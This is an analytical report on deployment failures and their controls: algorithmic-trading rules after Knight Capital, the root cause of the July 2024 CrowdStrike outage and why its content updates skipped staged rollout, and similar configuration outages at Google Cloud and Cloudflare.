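In *Regulatory Notice 15-09* (2015), the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which the US securities industry regulates its own firms, suggested practices for brokers that trade by algorithm. It drew them largely from its examinations and investigations, and warned that following them would not by itself satisfy a firm's legal duties. In June 2016 FINRA announced that the SEC had approved a rule requiring people who design, develop or significantly modify trading algorithms to register with FINRA. Registration lets supervisors identify a person behind a change, but it does not check the change.

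The European Union's binding requirements are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, which has applied since January 2018 to investment firms that use algorithmic trading. The United Kingdom kept its own version after leaving the EU. Charles Russell Speechlys, a law firm, summarises the main duties as testing, yearly self-assessment and an effective kill switch.

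| Gap at Knight | FINRA guidance for US firms | RTS 6 in the EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had to review the deployment | Approval steps that fit the scale of the change, and monitoring of whether staff follow them | A person whom senior management designates reviews each material change in advance |
| New code faced its first real programme orders at the market opening | A pilot phase of limited size where feasible, with real-time monitoring | Controlled deployment, plus simulation tests under market stress |
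| Nobody compared the router's output with its input | Reconciliation and alerts that quickly reveal unintended results | Pre-trade and post-trade controls at appropriate levels |
| No procedure for stopping SMARS | A way to disable the algorithm or its platform in very few steps | A kill switch that withdraws unexecuted orders immediately |
| Reviews that only confirmed existing controls | Periodic evaluation of whether controls remain adequate | A yearly self-assessment and validation, which senior management reviews |

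The kill switch withdraws unexecuted orders but does not undo trades, and most of the damage on 1 August came from shares Knight had already bought or sold. The switch would have helped only if someone had used it early and the router had then stopped sending new orders.

Article 11 of RTS 6, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 11 Management of material changes*, requires prior review only for material changes to the production environment, and the depth of the review should be in proportion to the change. A firm that defines "material" narrowly can therefore exempt some types of release from review, though it must still inform traders, compliance and risk staff of any change in how a system functions. Whoever had to classify Knight's reuse of an old flag might have seen it as a programming detail. Knight also changed the production environment when it removed the new code during the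 crisis, and a firm under pressure could easily forget to treat that as a change.

### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined how firms handle this in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which covered ten firms of different sizes that trade with their own money. The FCA read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, requested data, and met the firms to discuss particular points.

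Most of the ten firms had formal deployment procedures and a clear definition of a material change. Algorithms went live slowly and in phases, and some firms first sent small pilot trades and examined the results. Many reviewed an established algorithm entering a new market in the same way as a new algorithm. Some required a senior manager to approve every change, whether material or not. Some also searched for changes that staff had wrongly classed as immaterial, which is the practice most relevant to the weakness in Article 11. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and many had a barrier that Knight lacked, which stopped any order that breached a control from leaving the firm's internal gateway.

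Other firms had out-of-date policies, no documented definition of a material change, or no clear owner for parts of the deployment process. In some cases the board received no information about deployments. The review uses "some" and "most" without giving numbers, so it is hard to judge how common these problems were. Its evidence also came largely from the firms' own documents and answers, which are better evidence that a sensible procedure exists than that staff follow it when they are busy. The FCA asked firms for attestations, which are formal written confirmations, where it wanted proof of progress. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA's reply to a freedom of information request, gave the number of firms concerned as two.

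The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets supervisor, issued a briefing for national regulators on 26 February 2026 because they had been applying the rules differently. ESMA (2026) lists pre-trade controls, governance, testing and outsourcing as the main areas of disagreement, and also touches on the use of artificial intelligence in trading. The briefing is not binding, and firms that depart from it do not have to explain why, according to the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*.

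ESMA's briefing also covers what counts as algorithmic trading, according to the summary in Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026). EU law excludes systems that only route orders to trading venues. People at Knight called SMARS a router, but it also decided how to split each order and how many child orders to send, so it would probably have counted, though a simpler router with a similar fault might not have.

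## How did one CrowdStrike update crash millions of Windows computers?

Businesses install CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, on their computers to detect and stop attacks. On 19 July 2024 the company sent Falcon a small file of detection settings, and Windows computers around the world crashed. Many crashed again at every restart. The defect had been on live machines for less than five months before this file triggered it, compared with seven years at Knight.

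Nearly all the technical detail comes from two reviews by CrowdStrike. The *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) appeared five days after the crash. The *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) followed on 6 August, after shareholders and airline passengers had sued. Microsoft also published an analysis of the crash records, and the root cause analysis builds on it, so the description of the crash has some outside support. The description of how CrowdStrike tested its software comes only from the company.

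### The sensor and its settings

The part of Falcon that runs on a customer's computer, called the sensor, includes a driver, a program that runs inside the kernel, the core of Windows that controls memory and hardware. From there the sensor can detect programs starting and files changing, and can block either. If a driver in the kernel tries to read memory that does not exist, Windows halts the whole computer and shows a blue error screen, whereas it would close only the faulty program if an ordinary program did the same. CrowdStrike's driver loads early in start-up so that it is already monitoring the computer when malicious software tries to run.

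CrowdStrike can change what the sensor does by releasing a new version with new code. It can also send configuration updates, called Rapid Response Content, from its cloud servers to sensors already installed. These updates contain detection settings and let the company react quickly when attackers change their methods.

The settings depend on code called a Template Type, which CrowdStrike compiles into the sensor. A Template Type is like a blank form with a fixed list of fields, each of which holds one fact about a certain kind of event. A Template Instance is a completed form, in which an engineer has entered the pattern that the sensor should look for in each field. CrowdStrike bundles the instances for a Template Type into a channel file, which the sensor saves to the computer's disk.

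On 28 February 2024, CrowdStrike made version 7.11 of the sensor generally available. This version added a Template Type for interprocess communication (IPC), the exchange of data between programs on one computer. CrowdStrike wanted to detect new attacks that misuse named pipes, which are IPC channels that one program opens under a name so that another can connect. It delivered the instances for this Template Type in Channel File 291.

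Suppose the form had only three fields: the pipe's name, the program that opened it and the user who ran the program. To catch an attack tool that always gives its pipes names beginning with "upd", an engineer would enter that pattern in the first field and a wildcard, a symbol that matches anything, in the other two. The sensor would then flag every pipe with a matching name, whichever program opened it and whoever ran the program.

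The Content Validator checks each channel file for errors before CrowdStrike publishes it. The Content Interpreter, which is part of the sensor, reads the file on the customer's computer and compares relevant events there, such as the opening of a pipe, with the criteria in the file.

### Twenty-one fields and 20 values

The file in which CrowdStrike defined its Template Types listed 21 fields for the IPC type, but the sensor's code collected values for only 20 of them.

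| Part | Its job | Inputs it worked with |
|---|---|---|
| Template Type Definitions file | Lists the fields of each Template Type | 21 |
| Sensor code for the IPC Template Type | Collects the values that describe an event | 20 |
| Content Validator | Checks each new channel file against the definitions file | 21 |
| Content Interpreter | Compares the values with the criteria in the channel file | 20 |

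CrowdStrike does not explain how the two numbers came to differ. The consequences are easier to follow in a few lines of pseudocode, which leave out almost everything that the real program does:

```
values = facts about the event            (20 of them)

for n = 1 to 21:                          (one criterion per field)
    if criterion[n] is a wildcard:
        go on to the next n               (anything matches, so no need to look)
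    compare values[n] with criterion[n]
```

The mismatch did no harm as long as the 21st field contained a wildcard, because the program never tried to read a 21st value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two new Template Instances, one of which had a specific pattern in that field. The program then read past the end of the list for a value that did not exist, which programmers call an out-of-bounds read.

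The interpreter did not check that there were at least n values before reading the nth. This check would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added it on 25 July.

The sensor kept its 20 values as a list of 20 addresses, each pointing to an entry that held the length and location of a piece of text. The interpreter read one step past the end of the list and treated what it found there as another address. CrowdStrike published extracts from a crash dump, a copy of the memory that Windows saves when it fails. Judging by those extracts, the interpreter had reached the start of the first value's entry and probably picked up the length of a text along with some stray data. The code checked whether an address was empty, but this one contained meaningless data, so the interpreter tried to read from it and Windows stopped the machine.

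CrowdStrike had designed the interpreter to recover from faulty content, but it could not recover from this fault. According to the error message in the dump, the usual block of code for intercepting errors cannot catch this kind of fault.

After a computer received the new file, it crashed at the next IPC notification from Windows, when the interpreter first used the new criteria.

### How the fault passed each check

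CrowdStrike's build tools compiled the sensor without checking that the number of fields in the definitions file matched the number of values in the code. That check would have exposed the fault before CrowdStrike released version 7.11. On the day of the crash, CrowdStrike had a patch that added the check, and it put the patch into use eight days later.

Testers then checked the new Template Type manually and with 12 automated test cases. The automated tests covered every supported version of Windows and checked that the right data reached the interpreter and produced the right alerts. But their criteria came from a channel file with manually chosen contents, which had a wildcard in the 21st field of every instance. Running the same cases on more machines or more versions of Windows would not have exposed the bug.

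Each new Windows sensor also goes through extensive tests for Microsoft certification. Those tests use the channel files that exist at the time, so they could not cover a file that CrowdStrike wrote months later.

On 5 March CrowdStrike ran a stress test on a range of operating systems and workloads to check for slowdowns, excessive alerts and other harm to the computer. The test used an instance that matched any possible value. This was a sensible way to put a heavy load on the sensor, but it meant that the interpreter did not need to read the 21st value.

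CrowdStrike released the first real instance later the same day and three more between 8 and 24 April. All four worked as intended, which was good evidence about the fields they used, but none of them used the 21st field.

The Content Validator was the last check before the July release. CrowdStrike's July review said that a bug in the validator had let the bad instance through, but its August analysis showed that this was only part of the problem. The validator compared the new file with the definitions file, found 21 criteria for 21 fields, and passed it. It could have found the fault only by checking the file against what the sensor's code supplied.

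The July review gives three reasons why CrowdStrike trusted the new instances: the testing before the first release in March, the validator's checks, and the earlier releases. These provided almost no assurance about the 21st field, because the March tests and the earlier releases had all used wildcards there, and the validator assumed the wrong number of inputs.

CrowdStrike's process did not include a trial run of the new file. The company ran the first instance of a new Template Type in its test environment, but its description of the reforms implies that later instances were only validated, not run in a real interpreter, before release. It also sent these updates to all customers at once instead of in stages.

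### Seventy-eight minutes

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. It affected Windows computers that ran version 7.11 or later of the Falcon sensor and received the file between those times. It did not affect Mac or Linux computers.

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC, which was early afternoon in Sydney and just after midnight in New York. According to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*, the first reports came from Australia, and the trouble grew as companies elsewhere started their working day. By then CrowdStrike had long since withdrawn the file, and staff in Europe and America were mostly discovering machines that had crashed overnight.

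The usual figure of 8.5 million machines is an estimate Microsoft made soon after the crash. That averages about 109,000 a minute over the 78 minutes. CrowdStrike gives no number of its own in either review.

Withdrawing the file did little for a computer that had already crashed, because the sensor had saved a copy on its disk. When the computer restarted, the driver loaded early, read the saved file and crashed Windows again at the next IPC notification, often before the computer could download a corrected version. Someone had to start Windows in a limited mode that does not load the driver and delete the file. A technician who could normally repair a thousand computers over the network might have to visit each one. Delta Air Lines had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, according to ITPro.

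ITPro reports that 97 per cent of the affected devices were believed to be working again by 24 July. CrowdStrike says that at 5 p.m. Pacific time on 29 July, about 99 per cent as many Windows sensors were online as before the update. That count includes computers that never crashed, so more than 1 per cent of the crashed machines could still have been out of action. The count also normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so by 29 July CrowdStrike could no longer tell the last broken machines from ordinary fluctuation.

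### What it cost

The crash disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency phone lines. Airlines delayed up to 46,000 flights and cancelled more than 5,100 on the first day, according to a passenger complaint cited in Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*. The passengers also alleged that the failures affected the systems airlines use to calculate aircraft weight, check in travellers and run call centres, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Del Rio vs CrowdStrike order dismissing complaint*.

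The most quoted estimate of the cost, $5.4 billion, comes from Parametrix, a firm that insures companies against cloud outages. As Gizmodo notes, it covers only the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, though news reports often present it as the total for all affected companies. It omits smaller firms, public bodies and every company based outside the United States, so the worldwide cost was presumably higher. Parametrix also made the estimate without the companies' accounts.

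Delta puts its own losses at $550 million in lost revenue and added expenses, less $50 million saved on fuel, according to Stempel (2025), a Reuters report titled *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*. The disruption affected 1.4 million Delta passengers, so the net loss comes to about $360 per passenger. Delta is claiming this money in court, so it has reason to estimate high. Other airlines recovered faster, which suggests that something in Delta's own systems or response made the damage worse. CrowdStrike and Microsoft both say that Delta turned down their offers of help, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*.

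Some of these losses have since moved from one company to another, so adding up every company's claims would count some of them twice. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that United Airlines claimed on its cyber insurance, and the insurer replied that third parties had already compensated the airline in full.

CrowdStrike's share price fell 32 per cent in 11 days, cutting its market value by $25 billion. Its direct expenses have been far smaller. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its annual accounts, lists $60.1 million for the year to January 2025 and $117.7 million for the following year, after deducting expected insurance payments. CrowdStrike (2026) adds $18.1 million for the three months to April 2026. The total of about $196 million is well under half of what Delta says it lost, and excludes the revenue CrowdStrike gave up in concessions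 to keep its customers.

### Courts, regulators and outside reviewers

Shareholders sued on 30 July 2024, claiming that CrowdStrike had misled them about its testing. Citing former employees, they alleged that the company had "no test plans and no quality assurance team". That allegation is hard to reconcile with the tests CrowdStrike describes, but the court had to decide only whether the company had deceived investors. Judge Robert Pitman of the federal court in Austin dismissed the suit in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *CrowdStrike Defeats Shareholder Lawsuit Over Huge Software Outage* (2026) reports that he found two questionable statements about federal security requirements but no strong sign of intent to defraud. The shareholders did not amend their complaint or appeal. In March and April 2026, courts also dismissed the remaining suits that shareholders had brought against CrowdStrike's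 directors and officers on the company's behalf.

The passengers accused CrowdStrike of negligence in developing, testing and deploying the update. Pitman dismissed their case in June 2025, also without deciding whether the company had been negligent. The Airline Deregulation Act, a federal law, bars state-law claims that relate to airline services, and Pitman found that this holds even when passengers sue a supplier instead of the airline (quoted in CrowdStrike, 2025). The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal on 20 May 2026 in a one-word ruling, *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2026). The passengers asked all the judges of that court to rehear the case (Chiem, 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*). In September one of them asked the Supreme Court to take it, arguing that appeals courts disagree about how far the Act reaches (Curley, 2026,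 *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*).

No regulator appears to have published an account of the failure comparable to the SEC's order on Knight. The US Department of Justice and the SEC have asked CrowdStrike for information about the crash and about how it recorded revenue from certain customers. CrowdStrike's report for the quarter to April 2026 mentions no finding or charge by either agency. US authorities also investigated Delta's breakdown, but that inquiry concerned the airline, not CrowdStrike, and has been closed, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

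CrowdStrike hired two unnamed security firms to review the sensor's code and announced an independent review of its quality process from development to deployment. These reviews had only begun when the August analysis came out, so the analysis does not include their results. It does say that an independent reviewer had examined the out-of-bounds read, but only to support the narrower claim that the fault did not let anyone write to memory at will.

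Delta's lawsuit, filed in a Georgia state court in October 2024, is the most likely to test CrowdStrike's account. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, and a narrowed fraud claim alleging that CrowdStrike had promised not to put an unauthorised "back door" into Delta's computers. She dismissed other claims, including intentional misrepresentation. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* presents the ruling as a defeat for the airline, whereas Stempel reports that much of the case can go ahead. Stempel's reading is more relevant here because the negligence claim survived.

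That claim could affect how much CrowdStrike has to pay. Its lawyer expects the contract to limit any damages to "single-digit millions of dollars", but American courts often refuse to apply such limits to gross negligence. Ellerbe noted Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. She also noted that CrowdStrike's president had said publicly that the company did something "horribly wrong". At this stage a judge asks only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true, so she has not ruled that CrowdStrike was negligent.

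CrowdStrike's own analysis makes the allegation about a single computer hard to dispute. Any Windows computer running sensor version 7.11 that received the file would have crashed at the next IPC notification, so testing the file on one machine would almost certainly have exposed the fault. The harder question for the court is whether skipping that test was gross negligence or an ordinary mistake by a company whose other checks had all passed. According to CrowdStrike's filing for the quarter to April 2026, the parties were still in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. CrowdStrike's internal test records may come out then, though the parties could settle before anyone outside the case sees them.

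## Why did CrowdStrike's content updates skip the staged rollout?

In July 2024, CrowdStrike used a staged rollout for every new version of the Falcon sensor, but not for updates to the sensor's detection settings. Those updates went through an automatic check and then to all customers at once. The company had exempted this type of release from staging for about a decade.

CrowdStrike gave its fullest explanation two months after the crash, in *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (Meyers, 2024), which set out the company's position for a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. The hearing transcript, *An Outage Strikes* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025), adds his sworn answers to the members. Meyers runs CrowdStrike's threat intelligence, not its engineering, and could not say at the hearing how many validators checked each file. The committee's chairman, Mark Green, had hoped to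 question the chief executive.

### Two routes to the same computer

A new sensor version contains code, the machine-learning models that run on the customer's computer, and Template Types, which have fields that engineers later fill in with attack patterns. Developers run automated tests, including performance and stress tests, before and after they merge their work into the main code base. CrowdStrike then installs the version on its own machines (dogfooding), releases it to early adopters, and finally makes it generally available. After general release, customers can still set some of their computers to take the newest version and others to stay one or two versions behind.

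Rapid Response Content, CrowdStrike's name for its detection settings, had a much shorter release process. Once the Content Validator had passed a file, the system sent it to every online sensor.

| Step | New sensor version | Rapid Response Content before 19 July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Code, machine-learning models and Template Types | Patterns to look for, within existing Template Types |
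| Checks before release | Automated and manual tests, plus Microsoft certification | The Content Validator, plus a stress test when a Template Type was new |
| First to receive it | CrowdStrike's own staff | Every customer |
| Next to receive it | Early adopters, then customers generally | Nobody was left |
| Customer's choice | Newest version, or one or two versions behind | None |
| Frequency | Less often than content | 10 to 12 times a day |

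The July review says accurately that customers have complete control over the deployment of the sensor, but that control did not extend to content updates, which could also change what the sensor did. A bank that kept its cash machines two sensor versions behind, so that other companies would run into the bugs first, would still have received the faulty file on 19 July in the same release as everyone else. Whether the machines crashed would have depended on whether they were running version 7.11 or later, and 7.11 was nearly five months old by then.

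### Configuration data or code

CrowdStrike justified the difference by pointing to what the files contain. In both of its reviews, the company said that Rapid Response Content is configuration data, not code or a kernel driver. When Laurel Lee, a member of the subcommittee, asked whether the company had released the July update in phases, Meyers began by saying that CrowdStrike had not treated content as code because it was "strictly configuration information".

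Skipping the staged rollout was more reasonable than it may sound in hindsight. Each Template Type had already gone through the full sensor process, and a content update only filled in its fields. If the tested code could handle anything the validator passed, a bad update might miss an attack or raise thousands of false alarms, but the computer would keep running. CrowdStrike had also built the interpreter to recover from faulty content, which was another reason to expect a useless rule at worst.

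The exemption therefore rested on the assumption that the sensor could safely read any file that passed validation. The mismatch between 21 fields and 20 values made that assumption false, and no step in the release process for content updates tested it.

The line between data and code is also less clear than the labels suggest. A content file contains regular expressions, a compact notation for describing patterns in text, which the interpreter runs inside the kernel driver. The file may not be a program in the ordinary sense, but the driver's behavior depends on it. Eric Swalwell, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, argued that a company with such deep access to its customers' computers owes them rigorous quality checks on any update, "even if it is P-Code". (P-code is code in an intermediate form that another program interprets.) Judging an update by what it can do to the computer is a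 better test than going by the vendor's name for it.

Representative Carlos Gimenez asked whether the company had followed its internal processes that day, and Meyers said it had. Representative Morgan Luttrell asked whether the file had failed its test and gone out by accident, and Meyers replied that it had "tested as clean or good". So in an auditor's terms, the failure was in the control's design, not its operation. An auditor who checked only whether staff had run the validator on every file would have found no violations.

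Former employees have given a different account. According to a written question from Green, the news site Semafor reported in September 2024 that almost two dozen of them believed CrowdStrike put speed before quality. The company denied that poor quality control had caused the outage. Green also asked how many complaints about quality control CrowdStrike had received from employees in the past year, and the company gave no number. Former employees may have grievances, and a company facing lawsuits has reason to say little, so this exchange is weaker evidence of how CrowdStrike weighed speed against caution than the release process the company described.

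### The case for a fast route

Meyers told the subcommittee that CrowdStrike's founders built the company around the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a method from military planning in which whoever completes the cycle faster has the advantage. He said threats sometimes change minute by minute, and intruders are shortening the time between breaking into a network and stealing from it.

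He also compared the customer base to a vaccinated population. CrowdStrike collects trillions of events a day from its customers' computers, and what it learns from an attack on one customer can become a rule that protects the others. The value of such a rule depends on how soon it arrives. Suppose an intruder uses a new tool against a hospital in the morning, and by noon CrowdStrike has a rule that detects it. If the rule spread at the pace of a typical AWS deployment, four or five business days, the intruder could keep using the tool for most of a week against hospitals in the later waves.

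The number of updates also makes staging harder. At 10 to 12 updates a day, rolling each one out over four or five days would leave CrowdStrike with 40 to 60 in progress at any moment. If computers in one wave began to crash, engineers would first have to work out which update was responsible.

The fast route also had a good record. Meyers said that CrowdStrike had released content at this rate since it began using such updates, and that the validator was more than ten years old. That comes to roughly 40,000 releases over a decade, and Meyers knew of no earlier case of this fault. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, which is about 210 per update when spread over those releases. By that measure, the fast route was worthwhile if each update spared customers, on average, more trouble than 210 crashed computers would cause. Stopping one ransomware attack on a medium-sized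 company could easily do that.

The calculation understates the risk of the fast route for two reasons. First, one disaster in ten years is a poor basis for estimating how often disasters happen. Second, 8.5 million crashes on one morning are much worse than the same number spread over a decade, because every customer needs a technician at the same moment, and airlines and emergency lines fail together. Meyers's vaccination analogy also implies a risk, since a network that sends each lesson to all its members at once will spread a mistake just as fast.

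The argument for speed is also much stronger for some updates than for others. A rule that blocks an attack already under way is worth rushing. The July review describes the purpose of the 19 July update as gathering telemetry, meaning reports from customers' computers, on possible new attack techniques. Meyers described it to the subcommittee as part of an effort to update customers on a new threat. Neither description suggests that a delay of a few hours would have done much harm, and CrowdStrike had been sending out rules of this type since March. But the company chose how to release an update by its file type, so a rule for collecting information went out as fast as a rule for stopping an attack. Microsoft releases an Azure fix everywhere at once only as a very rare exception, which limits the risk to cases that need it. This requires somebody to judge each case, which is harder to do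 ten times a day than once a year.

CrowdStrike could have tested the file on one of its own machines in minutes. That delay would have made little difference to attackers, so the need for speed cannot explain why the company skipped the test.

Swalwell told the hearing about an earlier case, in which a faulty update from another security company, Symantec, caused blue-screen crashes in 2007. He said Symantec then began to release updates in increments, built a way to restore a computer automatically to a working state, and moved code out of the kernel. He asked whether CrowdStrike had considered this case when it designed its own process. Meyers did not address the Symantec case, but said he believed that treating content as code was not an industry standard even in September 2024. Both men may be right, since one company's reform does not make a standard, but Symantec's example undercuts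 any claim that security updates cannot be released in stages.

### Three more settings that went everywhere at once

CrowdStrike was not unusual in staging its code releases but not its data updates. Google did the same in part of its cloud business, with a similar result on 12 June 2025.

Google's incident report on that day concerns Service Control, which checks whether a request to a Google Cloud service is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May Google had added code for a new kind of quota check and released it region by region. The code ran only when it received a particular kind of policy, and none arrived during the rollout, so the staged release did not expose the fault. Two weeks later Google added a policy with some blank fields. Its database copied the policy to every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed around the world because the new code could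 not handle the blanks. Engineers found the cause within about ten minutes and finished switching off the faulty code in about 40 minutes, but one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

Google spread quota data instantly because quotas apply worldwide and it wanted every region to use the same figures, not because attackers forced it to move quickly. It has since said that it will replicate this data in increments, with time to detect problems, even where the business wants near-instant consistency.

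Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 had more to do with security. The company constantly updates its bot-detection models because bot operators keep changing their methods. But the error came from a change to a database's permissions, which made the database write duplicate entries into a file that the bot-detection system reads, doubling the file's size (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare's systems then sent the file to every machine in the network, where the software failed because the file exceeded its size limit (Cloudflare, 2025, as cited in Willison, 2025).

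Cloudflare later concluded that the software should have fallen back on safe default settings when it could not read the file. Bot detection would have lost some up-to-the-minute tuning. A short delay in such updates on an ordinary day would have roughly the same effect, which is small compared with two hours of failing websites.

Cloudflare's outage of 5 December is a better test of the argument for speed, because it began during a real emergency. A critical vulnerability in React, a widely used framework for building websites, had become public that week, and Cloudflare was trying to protect customers who used React. To inspect larger requests, the company raised the amount of each request that its firewall could hold in memory from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte. Cloudflare (2025) reports that it sent out this change through its gradual deployment system, despite the urgency.

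During that rollout, engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules did not support the larger size. They did not need the tool at the time and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off using a different system, which sends settings to every server within seconds. This second change caused the outage.

Cloudflare's December failure happened during an urgent security response, but the change that protected customers went through the slower rollout, and a housekeeping change took their websites down. The company's later plan, *Code Orange* (2025), attributes the faulty change to the need to get ahead of attackers, but Cloudflare's account from the day of the outage gives that explanation little support.

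Cloudflare released the setting at 08:47 UTC, and it had reached the whole network by 08:48, before the first automatic alert. That left almost no time for anyone to intervene. The alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal a minute later. Good monitoring shortened the outage.

The engineers had followed the written procedure and turned the tool off with a kill switch that Cloudflare keeps for disabling firewall rules that misbehave. The company had used the switch before, but never on a rule that runs a further set of rules. When the switch skipped that set, other code tried to read the missing results and failed because of a bug that had been there for many years. The case for instant effect is stronger for a halt control than for almost any other setting, since an operator may need it to stop harm in progress, but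 the tool in this case was harming nobody.

*The Pulse*, The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter for software engineers, described Cloudflare's December change as seemingly innocent but global, and as a repeat of November. Cloudflare largely agreed. After the November outage, it had planned to release configuration with the same precautions as software, but it had not finished when the second outage came 17 days later.

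### What Cloudflare changed

Cloudflare also had two release routes, similar to CrowdStrike's. New software went first to the traffic of Cloudflare's employees and then to a growing percentage of customers, starting with free ones, and the system could roll back a release automatically. Settings went through Quicksilver, an internal system that reaches 90 per cent of the company's servers within seconds. Cloudflare conceded in December 2025 that changing settings almost instantly is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

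That concession matters because of who made it. Cloudflare also sells protection against fast-moving attackers, and could have used the same defence as CrowdStrike.

Cloudflare stopped other changes to its network while it put better rollout and rollback systems in place. *Code Orange* (2026), which announced the end of the project on 1 May, describes a new system named Snapstone. It bundles configuration changes into a package, releases the package gradually, monitors the effect on the network and reverses the changes if something goes wrong. Software that cannot read a new configuration file now keeps the last one that worked, where possible. If no earlier file is available, each product either lets traffic through with reduced functions or stops it, as Cloudflare has chosen in advance.

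Before Snapstone, Cloudflare teams could roll out configuration changes in stages, but each team had to build its own system for this, and many did not. This suggests that such exemptions can last simply because the fast route is the default and the safe one is extra work for every team, even if the company never decided that speed matters more than safety.

According to the announcement, Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of the system that runs its customers' programs in one seven-day period in April 2026. Each went out in waves, often overlapping with the releases before and after it. That is about seven releases a day, not far below CrowdStrike's 10 to 12, so a company can run many staged releases at once if it has the tools to track them.

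Cloudflare says that "in most cases" its internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly. It first identified the routes it considered high-risk, so its protection depends partly on that judgement. The tool it switched off in December didn't affect customers' traffic, so a reviewer could easily have classed the setting that controlled it as low-risk.

### CrowdStrike's rings and customer controls

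CrowdStrike's August analysis lists the lack of staging as its sixth finding, and the remedy is close to the process the company already used for code. Every new content update now goes through its own tests, then to a canary group, then to successively larger rings, with a bake time after each promotion. CrowdStrike watches for crashes, slow computers and sudden jumps in false alarms, and withdraws the update if it finds a problem.

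Meyers told the hearing that content updates go first to CrowdStrike's own computers, then to customers who have joined an early adopter programme, and then to general release. Customers can delay updates beyond general release or refuse them altogether, and they can set this separately for different computers. A hospital could put a few office laptops in the early group, leave most machines on general release and hold back updates to the computers in its operating theatres.

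Customers who delay updates take on a different risk, as Meyers pointed out, because their machines lack the latest information about attacks. Troy Carter, a member of the subcommittee, asked whether CrowdStrike could override a customer's choice and push through an update against a serious threat. It cannot, so even the most urgent rules now reach these customers late. CrowdStrike used to make all of these decisions itself, and the change may be wrong for some customers, since a small firm without security staff is poorly placed to judge which updates can wait.

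The arrangement also needs enough customers to take updates early. Meyers recommended the early programme for customers' test machines, which is sensible for each customer. But test machines tend to be few and lightly used, and may not run the same software as a busy airport desk. If most customers wait for others to go first, CrowdStrike will learn less from the early programme about how updates will behave in general release.

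Andrew Garbarino, who chaired the subcommittee, asked whether CrowdStrike would be more conservative about the number of updates it sent, and Meyers said the company would keep updating as often as the threats required. He did not tell members how long an update waits in each ring, and the August analysis does not include this either, so outsiders cannot work out how much the rings slow CrowdStrike's updates.

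### What Microsoft and governments ask of other vendors

Microsoft met security companies in September 2024 to discuss safer ways of releasing updates. In June 2025 it set out version 3.0 of the Microsoft Virus Initiative (MVI), its programme for makers of Windows security software. Members must release product updates gradually through deployment rings, monitor the effects and test their incident response procedures.

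Microsoft's wording covers updates to security products in general, so a vendor cannot escape the requirement by classing a file as configuration, the loophole that mattered in July 2024. But Microsoft did not set ring sizes or waiting times in its announcement. A vendor could meet the wording with a first ring of a hundred machines and a five-minute wait, so the requirement's effect depends largely on how closely Microsoft checks.

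In October 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and Australia's cyber security centre published voluntary guidance for software makers, *Safe Software Deployment*. It covers planning, development and testing, internal use, a canary release, a controlled wider rollout, and using the lessons from each release to plan the next. An experienced release engineer would find little new in it, but a hospital or airline can use it as a list of questions for its suppliers.

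Microsoft is also trying to move some security software out of the kernel. Meyers was cautious about this, arguing that security products need kernel access partly to stop intruders from disabling them, as the criminal group Scattered Spider regularly tries to do. He said programs outside the kernel can crash too, but agreed with Swalwell that the damage would then stay within one program. Moving software out of the kernel would make each bad update less harmful, but a vendor could still send it to everybody at once.

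### Evidence that gradual release limits the damage

There is strong, though not conclusive, evidence that a staged rollout would have caught the fault of 19 July. The file crashed any computer with a recent enough sensor, so under the new system CrowdStrike's own machines would have failed first, giving the company a clear reason to stop the release. Green told the hearing he thought staged release alone would have prevented the outage.

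There is much less evidence about how well the new system works in general. The August analysis and the testimony describe how the rings work, but they date from the first weeks of the change and don't say how many faulty updates the rings had caught. A year or two without a repeat would not prove much either, because by Meyers's figures the old route had run for about a decade before it failed on this scale.

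Cloudflare accidentally provided a better test on 20 February 2026. As part of the same programme that followed its two outages, the company was automating a risky manual task, the removal of blocks of internet addresses that customers had asked it to stop handling. The new software sent its request with an empty value where the server expected an instruction, so the server returned every customer-owned block and the software began to delete them all (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*).

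The program worked through the list one step at a time. By the time an engineer stopped it, 50 minutes later, Cloudflare had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks. The affected customers' services became unreachable, and the last of them came back a little over five hours after the first withdrawals. At the same pace, the whole list would have taken about three and a quarter hours. If the program had withdrawn every block within seconds, as fast as Quicksilver could have distributed a setting, the engineer would have been too late to prevent any of the withdrawals.

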